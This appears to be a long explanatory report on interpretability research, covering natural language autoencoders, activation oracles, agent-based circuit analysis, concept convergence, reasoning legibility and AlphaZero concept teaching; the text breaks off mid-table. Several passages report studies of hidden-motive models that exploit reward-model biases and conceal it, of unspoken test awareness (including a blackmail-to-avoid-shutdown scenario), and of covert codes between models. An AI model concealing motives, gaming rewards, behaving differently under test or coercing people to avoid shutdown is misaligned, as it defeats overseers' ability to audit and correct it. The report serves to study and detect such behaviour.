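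ARC may not have much longer than that. Christiano told Patel in November 2026 that without a slowdown there was about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year (*Paul Christiano*, 2026).

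## How well AI interpreters explain today's models

People might never be able to read ARC's explanations, but other AI interpreters already describe language models in plain English. Researchers have tested these interpreters in several different ways.

### Turning activations into text

The most discussed of these interpreters is the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced in May 2026 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. An autoencoder compresses data, then tries to reconstruct it from the compressed form. Here the data are a language model's activations, and the compressed form is a few paragraphs of English.

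The autoencoder consists of two models, which both start out as copies of the target model. The *verbaliser* receives the target's activations at one point in a text, usually from a layer about two-thirds of the way through, and writes an explanation of up to about 500 tokens (words or pieces of words). The *reconstructor* sees only the explanation and tries to recover the original numbers. Training has three parts:

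1. Researchers cut off a text at a random point and record the target's activations there. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, reads the text and summarises what a language model would probably be tracking at that point. The verbaliser learns to write this summary from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to do the reverse.
2. The verbaliser then writes its own explanations of new activations, and the reconstructor turns each one back into numbers.
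3. Reinforcement learning makes the verbaliser more likely to write explanations that lead to small errors. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns to make better use of the explanations it receives.

Steps 2 and 3 repeat many times. If h is a list of activations, V the verbaliser, R the reconstructor and z an explanation, the two models are trying to minimise the loss

L = E_h E_{z∼V(h)} [‖h − R(z)‖²],

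which is the average squared distance between the original activations and the rebuilt ones. To make the loss easier to interpret, the researchers convert it into the *fraction of variance explained*:

FVE = 1 − L / E_h[‖h − h̄‖²],

where h̄ is the average of all the activations. A reconstructor that ignored the explanation and always guessed the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The autoencoders scored about 0.3–0.4 after the first step and 0.6–0.8 by the end of training.

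### What the reconstruction score measures

A score of 0.7 means that the squared error is 30% of what it would be if the reconstructor always guessed the average, not that the explanation contains 70% of what the model was thinking. Any score below 1 means that something is missing, as Yampolskiy would expect, but the score doesn't show whether the missing part matters, because an important fact, such as that the model has recognised a test, might account for very little of the variance.

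The score and the usefulness of the explanations can also move in opposite directions. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tested autoencoders throughout their training on a small open model, Qwen3-8B. Every measure of usefulness improved early on. Later, the explanations became worse at revealing which mathematical technique the model was using and when a text's author had lived, while the reconstruction score kept rising.

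The loss doesn't require the text to be readable. The summaries in the first step get the verbaliser writing English, and a penalty for drifting from that style keeps it doing so. In some early runs without the summaries, the text degenerated into gibberish while the score went up.

The two models could also develop a private code, in which ordinary words carry information a human reader would miss. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing explanations, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, which is good evidence against a code based on the exact wording.

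It is weaker evidence against a code based on false claims, because a paraphrase of a false claim keeps the claim. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) found such codes in small artificial systems where the right answers were known exactly. In all five runs of standard training, the verbaliser learned to state certain falsehoods that the reconstructor relied on. A second reconstructor, trained separately, could make little use of them.

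The text doesn't have to be true to achieve a low loss, either. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a good reconstruction shows only that the text picks out the right activation. Similarly, if you ask a friend to look for the tall man in the grey coat, they may well find him even if his coat is green.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether the reconstructor in one released autoencoder could tell right explanations of an activation from wrong ones. It chose the activation's own explanation over explanations of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was the same explanation with one claim made false, it preferred the original only 60% of the time, which could easily be chance given a sample of 35 and a standard error of almost 7 points. Human readers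 would be at a further disadvantage, since the reconstructor's choices were compared with the real activation, which people can't read. However, the experiment treated the verbaliser's own explanation as true, and such explanations usually contain many false claims already.

### Invented details

In one example from *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) gave a model a text saying that Jonn Hart was the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation was right that the text revealed somebody's real name, but it gave the name as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell. Inventing details like this is called confabulation. The last two surnames sound a bit like the right one, which may be why a false claim can still help the reconstructor.

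Lek and colleagues used another AI model to check the explanations from four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. Between 76% and 93% of the claims in the explanations had no support in the source text or contradicted it. Yet the explanations contained enough information about the text for a model that saw only an explanation to pick the true continuation from ten options 97–99% of the time.

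Some unsupported claims might still be true of the model. A model reading about a Korean dynasty may well activate its representation of a particular king whom the text never mentions. An explanation that said the text mentioned the king would be wrong about the text but right about what the model represented. This can't account for "Kristopher Ellis", though, and the two kinds of error are hard to tell apart.

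More training doesn't seem to reduce false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, the rate rose as reconstruction improved. Dingeto's results suggest that this is because training can't do much to discourage falsehoods that have no effect on the reconstruction score. Changing a specific claim to a false one detectably changed the reconstruction for only about 2% of claims, though the true figure is probably higher because the test misses many cases.

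A more direct remedy is to reward true claims. When Bazzani and Mossing did this briefly at the end of training, the explanations became substantially more accurate. When they did it throughout a long training run, the explanations became vague and full of hedges, which is unsurprising, since the easiest way to avoid false claims is to say very little.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend focusing on the themes of the explanations and giving more weight to claims that recur at several neighbouring words. Both rules improve accuracy, but the evidence for them comes from claims about the source text, which anyone can check by reading the text. People mostly want interpreters to explain what a model believes or intends, and claims about beliefs and intentions need a different kind of test.

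### Editing a rhyme and tracing a bug

If an explanation describes something that affects the model's behaviour, changing the explanation and feeding the change back into the model should alter what the model does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on Claude Opus 4.6. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model added a second line ending in "rabbit". The explanation of its activations at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit, so the model seemed to be planning the rhyme.

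The researchers rewrote the explanation, replacing the rabbit with a mouse, the carrots with cheese and "habit" with "house". The reconstructor turned both versions into activations, and the researchers added the difference to the model's own activations at that point. When the added change was large enough, the model stopped writing "rabbit" and often ended the line with "mouse" or "house". This worked about half the time, and some of the endings were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

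Pushing a model towards mice might make it write "mouse" whether or not it had planned a rhyme. Another experiment avoids this problem. The model's instructions implied that it would be rewarded for even numbers, and it usually gave an even number although the user had asked for an odd one. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation, the model gave odd numbers much more often. This is better evidence that the explanation had captured something behind the choice. But the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers had trouble reproducing it through Anthropic's public interface.

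The autoencoder also helped diagnose a bug in an early version of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. In one case the explanations referred to Russian well before the user mentioned vodka, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the vodka to champagne. The researchers suspected that the training data included messages translated into English whose replies had been left in the original language, and they found some when they searched the data.

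The tool's developers think people should use it this way, as a source of ideas to check by other means. But people might have had the same idea without it. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) described the bug, but not its cause, to two older Claude models and asked for five guesses. Opus 4.1 named the right cause in its first three guesses in all ten attempts, and Opus 4.5 did so in six out of ten. The models did about as well or better on three other cases from the autoencoder paper, including the rhyme.

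### Finding a hidden motive

A motive is harder to guess when someone has deliberately hidden it. In an *auditing game*, researchers train a model to have a secret aim and see whether an auditor can find it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had been trained on fake documents about 52 biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. It had then learned to exploit most of these biases and to conceal this. For example, it put chocolate in recipes because the documents claimed that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate.

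The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and it won if it discovered the motive behind the odd behaviour. Anthropic reports that when the auditor couldn't see the training data, it won 12–15% of the time with the autoencoder and less than 3% without it, even when it had other interpretability tools.

That is a large improvement, but the auditor still missed the motive at least 85% of the time. If you think there is a 50% chance that a model has a hidden motive, and an audit that detects 15% of such motives finds nothing, your estimate should fall only to about 46%, even if the audit never raises false alarms. A positive finding would be much more useful, because investigators could follow it up.

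The researchers also had an advantage that real auditors would lack. Earlier work on the same model had shown which layer contained information about reward-model bias, so the researchers trained the autoencoder on that layer. Autoencoders trained on a later layer revealed some of the individual biases, but their output never mentioned reward models.

### Unspoken awareness of being tested

Models sometimes write that they suspect they are being tested, but they might also recognise a test without mentioning it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the autoencoder to look for such cases in Opus 4.6. Running it on every word of a long transcript would take too much compute, so they picked 50 random tokens from each transcript and flagged it if any of the 50 explanations referred to a test.

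In a test of whether the model would take destructive actions while coding, they flagged 16% of transcripts, although the model never wrote that it suspected anything. They flagged 26% of transcripts on SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of programming problems, and less than 1% of real conversations with users.

Nobody can directly observe whether the model thought it was being tested, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed as expected. Besides comparing tests with real use, they pushed the model's activations towards a representation of being tested, which raised the measure, and away from it, which lowered the measure. When they rewrote test questions to look like ordinary requests, the measure fell or stayed the same. These results are fairly strong evidence that the autoencoder detects something related to test awareness.

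The percentages themselves are much less informative. Checking 100 tokens instead of 50 would presumably flag more than 16% of transcripts, so 16% isn't the share of tests the model recognised. In a scenario where the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, the autoencoder detected suspicion of a test less often than the model openly stated it. There were also false alarms in two of 50 real coding transcripts, and in both the user was designing tests for AI models.

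Asking the model afterwards whether it had been in a test may not reveal whether it realized this at the time. The question might prompt it to notice clues it had missed, and a deceptive model could lie.

### Asking questions about activations

Users can't choose what a natural language autoencoder's explanation is about, but they can ask an *activation oracle* specific questions. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) describe a model trained to help a user guess a secret word without ever writing it. From that model's activations, the oracle could identify both the game and the word, "tree".

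Questions make the tool more convenient, but they also make it easier for the oracle to give plausible answers that have no basis. Asking whether a model thinks its user is Russian, for example, already suggests an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that rewording a question could change the oracles' scores by about 10%. When they asked one about a request to bypass electronic locks, it gave a confident but made-up answer about memorable brand names, which had nothing to do with the request.

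*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle can often reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and then base its answer on that text. The answer may be right without adding anything to what you could learn from the transcript.

### Predicting the effect of a changed prompt

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues tested how much interpretability tools help an AI interpreter beyond what it can learn from the transcript alone. They had the interpreter predict when a model would have behaved differently, which is probably the most direct test of comprehension so far.

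They built a system called CHIVE, which finds odd behaviour and works out what causes it:

1. It runs a target model on thousands of prompts, mostly from real users, and collects 30 answers to each.
2. An investigator, Claude Opus 4.6, picks out surprising behaviour.
3. The investigator edits the prompt in various ways and measures how often the behaviour occurs after each edit.
4. A separate judge checks whether the experiments support the investigator's explanation.

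One of the target models, Google's open model Gemma-3-27B, had to explain code with a function called randomNum, which took inputs named "max" and "min". The function multiplied a random fraction by "max", rounded down and added "min", so the inputs 10 and 2 would give a number from 2 to 11. In 26 of 30 answers, Gemma wrongly treated "max" as the upper limit. When the investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b", Gemma made this mistake in only one of 30 answers, which showed that the misleading names had caused it.

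The researchers turned such experiments into claims that a certain edit would change how often the behaviour occurred. They counted a claim as true if the edit had changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and false if by at most 15. Claude Opus 4.8 then read the original transcript and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In some runs it could also use an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder on Gemma's activations.

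The table gives the results for 1,294 claims, with two other companies' models as predictors for comparison. Each score is the chance that the predictor gives a higher probability to a random true claim than to a random false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| What the predictor could use | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
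| Transcript and natural language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the predictors, and two of the tools made Gemini's predictions much worse. The result was the same for a second target model and for different numbers of tool calls. Claude Fable 5 searched overnight for better ways to use the tools but found none that improved the predictions.

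The predictors did use the tools. In one case, Gemma wrongly described a piece of code as a trick to prevent compiler optimisations. The autoencoder's explanations repeatedly mentioned that idea but not the surrounding code, so the predictor correctly concluded that Gemma would make the same mistake if the surrounding code were removed.

In another case, a user asked about streamers' goals on the video site Twitch without naming a channel. Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", a name it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. But xqc is also a famous streamer, and the explanations mentioned famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

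The main problem seems to be that the tools reveal what a model represents but rarely what causes what. The autoencoder's explanations usually mentioned both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but they explicitly connected the two for only 3 of the 479 true claims the researchers examined.

### Whether the result carries over to audits

A difference in what they had to find could explain why the same tools helped in the auditing game but not in CHIVE. Training a secret into a model tends to leave concepts in its activations that have nothing to do with the conversation. An auditor who sees references to reward models in the activations for an omelette recipe knows that something is odd. In CHIVE, the cause was usually a feature of the prompt, which the predictor could already see.

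In a summary of the same work, Karvonen and colleagues give further reasons why their result may not apply to audits of new models. Most of the behaviour in CHIVE was simple, such as coding mistakes and odd choices in stories. Auditors may investigate more sophisticated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader, which might have clearer representations. They can also focus on the most surprising explanations, which may be more informative than average. And they often want to know what a model believed, such as whether it thought it had permission to get around a restriction.

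Karvonen and colleagues point out that the last reason is weaker than it looks. Learning that a model thought it had permission is reassuring only if the model would have behaved differently without that belief. That is a claim about cause and effect, which the tools failed to help with. The researchers conclude that such claims should count only as suggestive evidence until someone confirms them by experiment.

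A better reason for hope is that the predictors were much more capable than Gemma and may have needed little help to understand its transcripts. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age, a book's period or an essayist's native language. Qwen was usually more accurate when it read explanations of its own activations than when it read the text. The much stronger Opus 4.8 was more accurate than Qwen in both cases when it read the text. An interpreter may therefore be most useful to a reader who is no more capable than the target model, as people would be if the target were superhuman. But the researchers could measure accuracy only because they already knew the answers.

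CHIVE also provides evidence against the idea that a model is its own best interpreter. Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to predict how edits would change their own behaviour. They also trained each model to predict the other's behaviour, using the same data the other had learned from. Both models improved greatly with training, but neither predicted itself better than the other model did. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* had found that models were better at explaining themselves, using the same pair on a narrower task. This advantage may be real but fragile, or it may take more training data to show up in varied cases.

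### Agents that run experiments

The tools in CHIVE only read activations. AI agents can also run experiments on a network's components, as human researchers do when they study circuits.

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) presents HYVE, an agent that examines a circuit one component at a time. It observes the component's activations, proposes what the component does and writes code to test the proposal. If the test fails, it tries again, up to three times. The researchers ran it on 84 circuits in small artificial networks based on known programs, so they knew the right answers. For example, one network calculated what fraction of the letters so far were "x".

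The agent was tested with four different language models. The best version put 79% of components into the right one of five categories, while always choosing the most common category would have been right 44% of the time. The version that was best at describing whole circuits identified the overall task 83% of the time. But descriptions of what individual components did scored at most 0.59 out of 1.

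The stronger models rarely proposed anything their observations didn't support. Most of their failures came in testing those proposals. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but only 52% of its code ran without errors. The figure for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 93%, but its tests were less thorough. When Sonnet worked without HYVE's fixed procedure, it tested cause and effect in only 15 of 31 cases, and in four cases it guessed the answer from the examples without loading the network.

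Khan and colleagues also tried HYVE on a real language model, Llama-3-8B, using a ten-component circuit that adds three numbers. Sonnet explained eight components correctly, GPT-5.4 six and Gemini 3.1 Pro only one. Gemini often assumed that a component produced the answer because its activity was correlated with the answer. In all these tests the researchers told the agent where the circuit was, so it did not have to find it.

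*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes another system, InterpAgent, which does some of the searching. It is designed to take a request such as "find features related to Spanish", pick out candidates and refine their descriptions by testing them on new examples. The search is broad, and a language model then rejects at least 96% of the candidates.

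Refinement can help. An automatic label described one feature as responding to expressions of knowledge about technology and troubleshooting, but after a few tests the agent found that it responded to informal French about those subjects. For another feature, the agent found several unrelated descriptions that fitted about equally well and reported that there was no single explanation.

Overall, a refined description beat the original for 64–83% of features, depending on the language model. This is less impressive than it looks, because up to four refined descriptions competed with each original. With four, a refined one would come top 80% of the time even if all five descriptions were equally good.

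### Interpreters about as capable as their targets

The natural language autoencoders in these experiments were built from copies of their targets, and the agents were far more capable than the networks they studied. None of the experiments shows what happens when the target is much more capable than the interpreter or uses concepts that people lack.

They do show that matching the target's ability isn't enough to explain it accurately. A verbaliser that starts out as a copy of a model still invents most of its details, and an agent that can write professional software still misdescribes parts of a network that counts letters. These failures have fairly ordinary causes, such as a training score that can be high despite falsehoods, tools that don't track cause and effect, and code that crashes. Better training and newer models may well fix many of them. At present, an interpreter about as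 capable as its target can give investigators good leads, but they still have to run an experiment to find out which are true.

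## Whether more capable models think in more or less human concepts

A superhuman model will be much easier to explain if it works with concepts that people already have. Some researchers predict that models' concepts become more alike, and more like ours, as the models improve. Others predict that the concepts start to become alien at some point.

### Convergence and Olah's curve

The alignment researcher John Wentworth conjectures that most things affect the rest of the world almost entirely through a few summary properties, such as temperature. According to his *natural abstraction hypothesis*, many kinds of mind will learn the same summaries, and these are mostly the concepts people already use.

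*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar claim about neural networks, that they are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Few ways of representing the world work well for many tasks at once, so a model that has to do more tasks has fewer options. Larger networks are more likely to find the best option, and networks tend to learn simple solutions, which narrows the choice further. The paper accepts that the argument may fail for special-purpose systems, which can use shortcuts that have little to do with reality.

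Chris Olah, a pioneer of interpretability, made the opposite prediction, which Evan Hubinger reported in a 2019 blog post, *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*. In Olah's view, very simple models are easy to interpret, and somewhat better ones are harder because they are too limited to learn the concepts they need and use confused ones instead. He expected models' concepts to become clearer and more familiar as they approach human ability, then increasingly alien as they surpass it. Yudkowsky is more pessimistic, since he expected even GPT-3's thoughts to look alien.

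Wentworth and Olah expect much the same until models reach human ability. If models' concepts have become more human-like so far, that is evidence against Yudkowsky's view but not against Olah's.

### Agreement between models

Huh and colleagues tested for convergence with 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each image, they found the ten others that a vision model represented most similarly. They then found the ten captions that a language model represented as most similar to that image's caption, and counted how many items the two lists shared. For models A and B, n items and lists of length k, the score is

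(1/n) Σᵢ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k,

where N_A(i) is the set of item i's k nearest neighbours according to A. Unrelated models would score about 0.01. Better language models scored higher, but the highest score was only 0.16, so even the best pairs agreed on fewer than two neighbours out of ten.

Some measures of similarity also exaggerate the trend. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that larger models can look more similar by chance, because they have more numbers per input and more layers to pick the best match from. The researchers corrected for this by shuffling the captions and measuring how much similarity remained. After the correction, the correlation between similarity and a language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on a common measure of overall similarity, but stayed at about 0.85 on a measure of shared neighbours.

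However, shared neighbours are a crude test when there are only 1,024 images. If the set contains only two cars, they will probably be neighbours in both models. With millions of images, a car's nearest neighbour might be a car in the same pose in the vision model, but a caption about the same make of car in the language model. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) found that the score between vision and language models fell from 0.135 to 0.008 when the set grew to 15 million. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger sets. The upward trend also did not continue in recent language models when the researchers measured ability by reasoning and knowledge tests.

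That failure may have been partly due to poor captions. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, tested 21 language models, including newer ones. With detailed captions, similarity to a vision model correlated at 0.66 with scores on a general-knowledge test, compared with 0.46 for the Wikipedia captions. It had no significant correlation with scores on a mathematics test, as one would expect, since photographs have little to do with arithmetic. We therefore can't learn much from this comparison about abstract ideas, which are probably the ones people would most need explained.

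Even language models agree with one another mainly about broad distinctions. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (Wu and Khosla, 2026) compared how 16 models represented the distances between sentences. The models' distances had a correlation of about 0.53 across all pairs of sentences but only about 0.10 among the closest pairs. Some of this drop is expected, because correlations tend to be lower over a narrow range. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar limit between vision and language models. More capable models increasingly agreed on which items were related, but much less on how far apart they were.

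### Similarity to people

Models could agree with one another and still use concepts that people lack, so researchers have also compared them with people directly. *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) found that larger models came closer to people's ratings of meaning, especially for some aspects of time and perception. Size helped less with emotion, agency, social inference and causal structure, which an AI interpreter would need to convey to explain what a model intends.

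Other comparisons found that size mattered little. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) compared 77 open models with people's judgements of which objects are similar. The width of a model's layers predicted how well it matched people better than its total size or the amount of training data did. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2026) found that three Gemma models matched people about equally well in how they represented sarcasm, idioms and slang, though the largest model was less than four times the size of the smallest.

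The best-known evidence for divergence comes from reading times. People slow down at unexpected words, and a language model gives a measure of how unexpected a word is, called its *surprisal*:

surprisal = −log₂ P(word | the words before it).

In early studies, better language models predicted people's reading times more accurately. But *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit to Human Reading Times?* (Oh and Schuler, 2022) found that larger models predicted them less accurately. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) supports Oh and Schuler's result. The models that fit best resemble simple n-gram models, which predict each word from only the few before it.

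*Do better ImageNet classifiers assess perceptual similarity better?* (Kumar, Houlsby and colleagues, 2022) reported a similar rise and fall in vision models. As image classifiers became more accurate, they matched people's judgements of visual similarity better up to a point, and then worse.

These results have the shape of Olah's curve, but they are weak evidence for alien concepts. A model that predicts text better than people do must make different predictions. If it has memorised a famous speech, for example, none of the words will have a high surprisal, while someone hearing the speech for the first time will often be surprised. The model knows more than the listener, but it could have exactly the same concepts.

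### Cammarata's essay on legible neurons

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had been wrong to give up on interpreting neurons one by one. The most famous neuron that seemed to mix unrelated concepts, found in an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it responded to a V shape common to both, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

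Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". He estimates that in Qwen3-32B, a language model with 32 billion parameters, about 90% of poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3. Many neurons whose behavior looks incoherent seem to have started with a simple function. One first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

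Cammarata trained versions of an image model across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly legible at every size. The smaller ones had coarser concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, but not more confused ones. Legibility also doesn't seem to have fallen yet in the largest language models he examined. If he is right, these findings are good evidence against Yudkowsky's expectation and also count against part of Olah's curve.

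He calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job. Two later studies support parts of it:

- Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, had AI agents write descriptions of neurons in a model with 35 billion parameters. Another model used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would respond to a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random text. This is a fairly easy test, since a vague description of a "Colorado" neuron is enough to rule out most random passages. Cammarata was also one of the researchers.
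- Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's output. One neuron added "John" both for the author of a Gospel and for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled.

*Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considers the essay little more than a hunch, and that Hilton wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Cammarata and Hilton could both be right, because researchers can know what each neuron responds to without knowing how millions of them produce an answer.

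The unexplained 2–4% still amounts to roughly 65,000 to 130,000 poles, because Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons with two poles each. If the model has any alien concepts, many of them are probably among these poles. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) also notes that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the same methods work on those companies' closed models.

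### Written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and some of this text has become strange. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found fragments such as "Ear illusions" in the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5, as Sullivan and Koller (2026) recount in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*. They define a model's *language drift* as

LD(π) = E_x[D_KL(P(· | x) ‖ π(· | x))].

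P gives the probabilities of the reasoning and answers people would write for a prompt x, π gives the model's probabilities, and D_KL measures how much the two differ. Sullivan and Koller prove that drift has no upper limit if training rewards only correct final answers. Training a model to imitate a fixed set of examples does limit drift. They also prove that any limit on drift reduces the highest reward a model can achieve, and conclude that developers can't keep reasoning readable without losing some performance.

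The theorem doesn't support that conclusion, because this definition of drift covers answers as well as reasoning. People sometimes answer wrongly, so even if a model explained itself in perfect English, its drift would grow without limit as its chance of a wrong answer approached zero. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that drift can come entirely from the answers. But they argue that if people usually fail at a problem, a model that kept to human reasoning would have to write wrong reasoning before right answers, so its words must have changed meaning. The model could instead write correct reasoning that people hadn't thought of, as a mathematician does when solving an open problem.

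Their experiments are more worrying. Drift appeared when small models learned tasks they couldn't already do, which is the kind of learning a superhuman model would need. Models trained in separate runs also developed different language, so one might be unable to read another's reasoning even if both learned the same task.

Readability doesn't always fall as models improve, though. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave weak models growing portions of stronger models' reasoning and recorded how often they reached the right answer. Across 12 open models, reasoning from the more accurate ones helped slightly less (correlation −0.39). The most accurate model ranked second to last in how much its reasoning helped, but Kimi-K2-Thinking, the third most accurate, ranked first. The researchers used only problems that all 12 models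 had solved, which leaves out the hardest ones. *Ring-Zero* (2026) describes a trillion-parameter model that learned to write well-structured reasoning although its developers didn't train it to follow any format.

Strange language and strange concepts can also occur separately. A stenographer's notes are unreadable to most people but may record an ordinary conversation. Readable text, in turn, can fail to show which parts of the reasoning matter. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) measured how much each step of a model's reasoning affected its answer, then tested whether the text alone revealed which steps were important. The text revealed this reasonably well when the answer was wrong, but hardly at all when the answer was right.

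### Inherited concepts and small differences

Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they would start out with largely human concepts even if very different ones worked just as well. Huh and colleagues note that developers often try to build human-like systems, which could make models converge for reasons unrelated to the structure of the world. The similarities found so far are therefore weak evidence about what a model would learn without human examples. Models may move away from human concepts as developers rely more on training that rewards only results.

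Similarity scores can miss important differences. Wu and Khosla found that changing who did what to whom in a sentence affected agreement between models much less than changing what words like "not" and "every" applied to. A score like theirs might barely reflect the difference between a user deceiving an AI and an AI deceiving a user. A model's concept of consent could also match ours in every case researchers tested but differ in situations nobody has met yet.

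But people may still be able to learn a concept that no one has today, just as physics students learn concepts that are new to them. Programs that became superhuman at chess without studying human games are a better test of whether people can do this than language models are, and researchers have tried to teach some of these programs' concepts to strong players.

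## Whether people can learn what a superhuman model knows

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess only by playing against itself, yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath et al., 2022) found many human chess concepts in its activations. However, *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder et al., 2025) found that such concepts were harder to detect in the deeper layers of another strong chess model.

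In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. They then tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

### Finding a concept that nobody has

Researchers usually look for a concept in a network by training a probe on examples of it, but nobody can pick out examples of a concept that no person has. Schut and colleagues used AlphaZero's own preferences instead. They assumed that each concept corresponds to a direction in the network's activations, which is a list of weights v. If z is the list of activations for a chess position, the weighted sum v·z measures how strongly the concept is present. They found these directions as follows:

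1. They collected positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. One version was 75 rating points stronger, enough to score about 61% against the other, so its choices in these positions probably depended on something it had learned late in training.
2. Before each move, AlphaZero searches through possible continuations. The researchers took the continuation it preferred and some worse ones it had considered, and recorded the activations at every step of each.
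3. They looked for a direction that gave the preferred continuation a higher score at every step. In symbols, they minimised ‖v‖₁ such that v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ for every step t, where z⁺ comes from the preferred continuation and z⁻ from a worse one. Here ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of the weights, and keeping it small makes most of them zero. (The inequality needs some margin in practice, since otherwise a list of zeros would satisfy it.) For plans that work by avoiding something, they reversed the inequality.
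4. They searched for other positions where the same direction separated the preferred continuation from a worse one. These became puzzles, with AlphaZero's move as the solution.

This procedure produces many directions that are useless or that correspond to ideas people already have, so the researchers applied two filters. The first tested whether another AI could learn the concept. They took an early version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20% of a concept's puzzles, trained it on some of the puzzles and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and they kept a concept only if its puzzles helped more than the random positions did. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

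The second filter was novelty. The researchers ran AlphaZero's network on positions from grandmasters' games and on positions from AlphaZero's own games, and found the main directions in which the activations varied in each set. They then tried to rebuild each concept v from the first k of these directions:

novelty = min_β ‖v − Σᵢ βᵢuᵢʰ‖² − min_γ ‖v − Σᵢ γᵢuᵢᵃ‖²,

where the uʰ come from human games and the uᵃ from AlphaZero's. A positive score means that AlphaZero's games give a better reconstruction. The researchers kept a concept only if its score was positive for every k they tried, which removed another 27.1% of those that were left.

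This is a reasonable test of whether a concept shows up in human play, but it can't establish that no human has the idea. Grandmasters might know a manoeuvre but think it is bad, or rarely get a chance to use it. The two sets of games also differed only modestly overall. In one layer, the activations from AlphaZero's games varied in 8,269 independent directions and those from human games in 7,857.

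### Teaching the grandmasters

Each grandmaster studied three or four concepts, and no two studied the same ones. They began by solving four puzzles per concept without help. Then they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations. Finally, they tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody explained the moves to them or told them which puzzles shared a concept.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
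|---|---|---|
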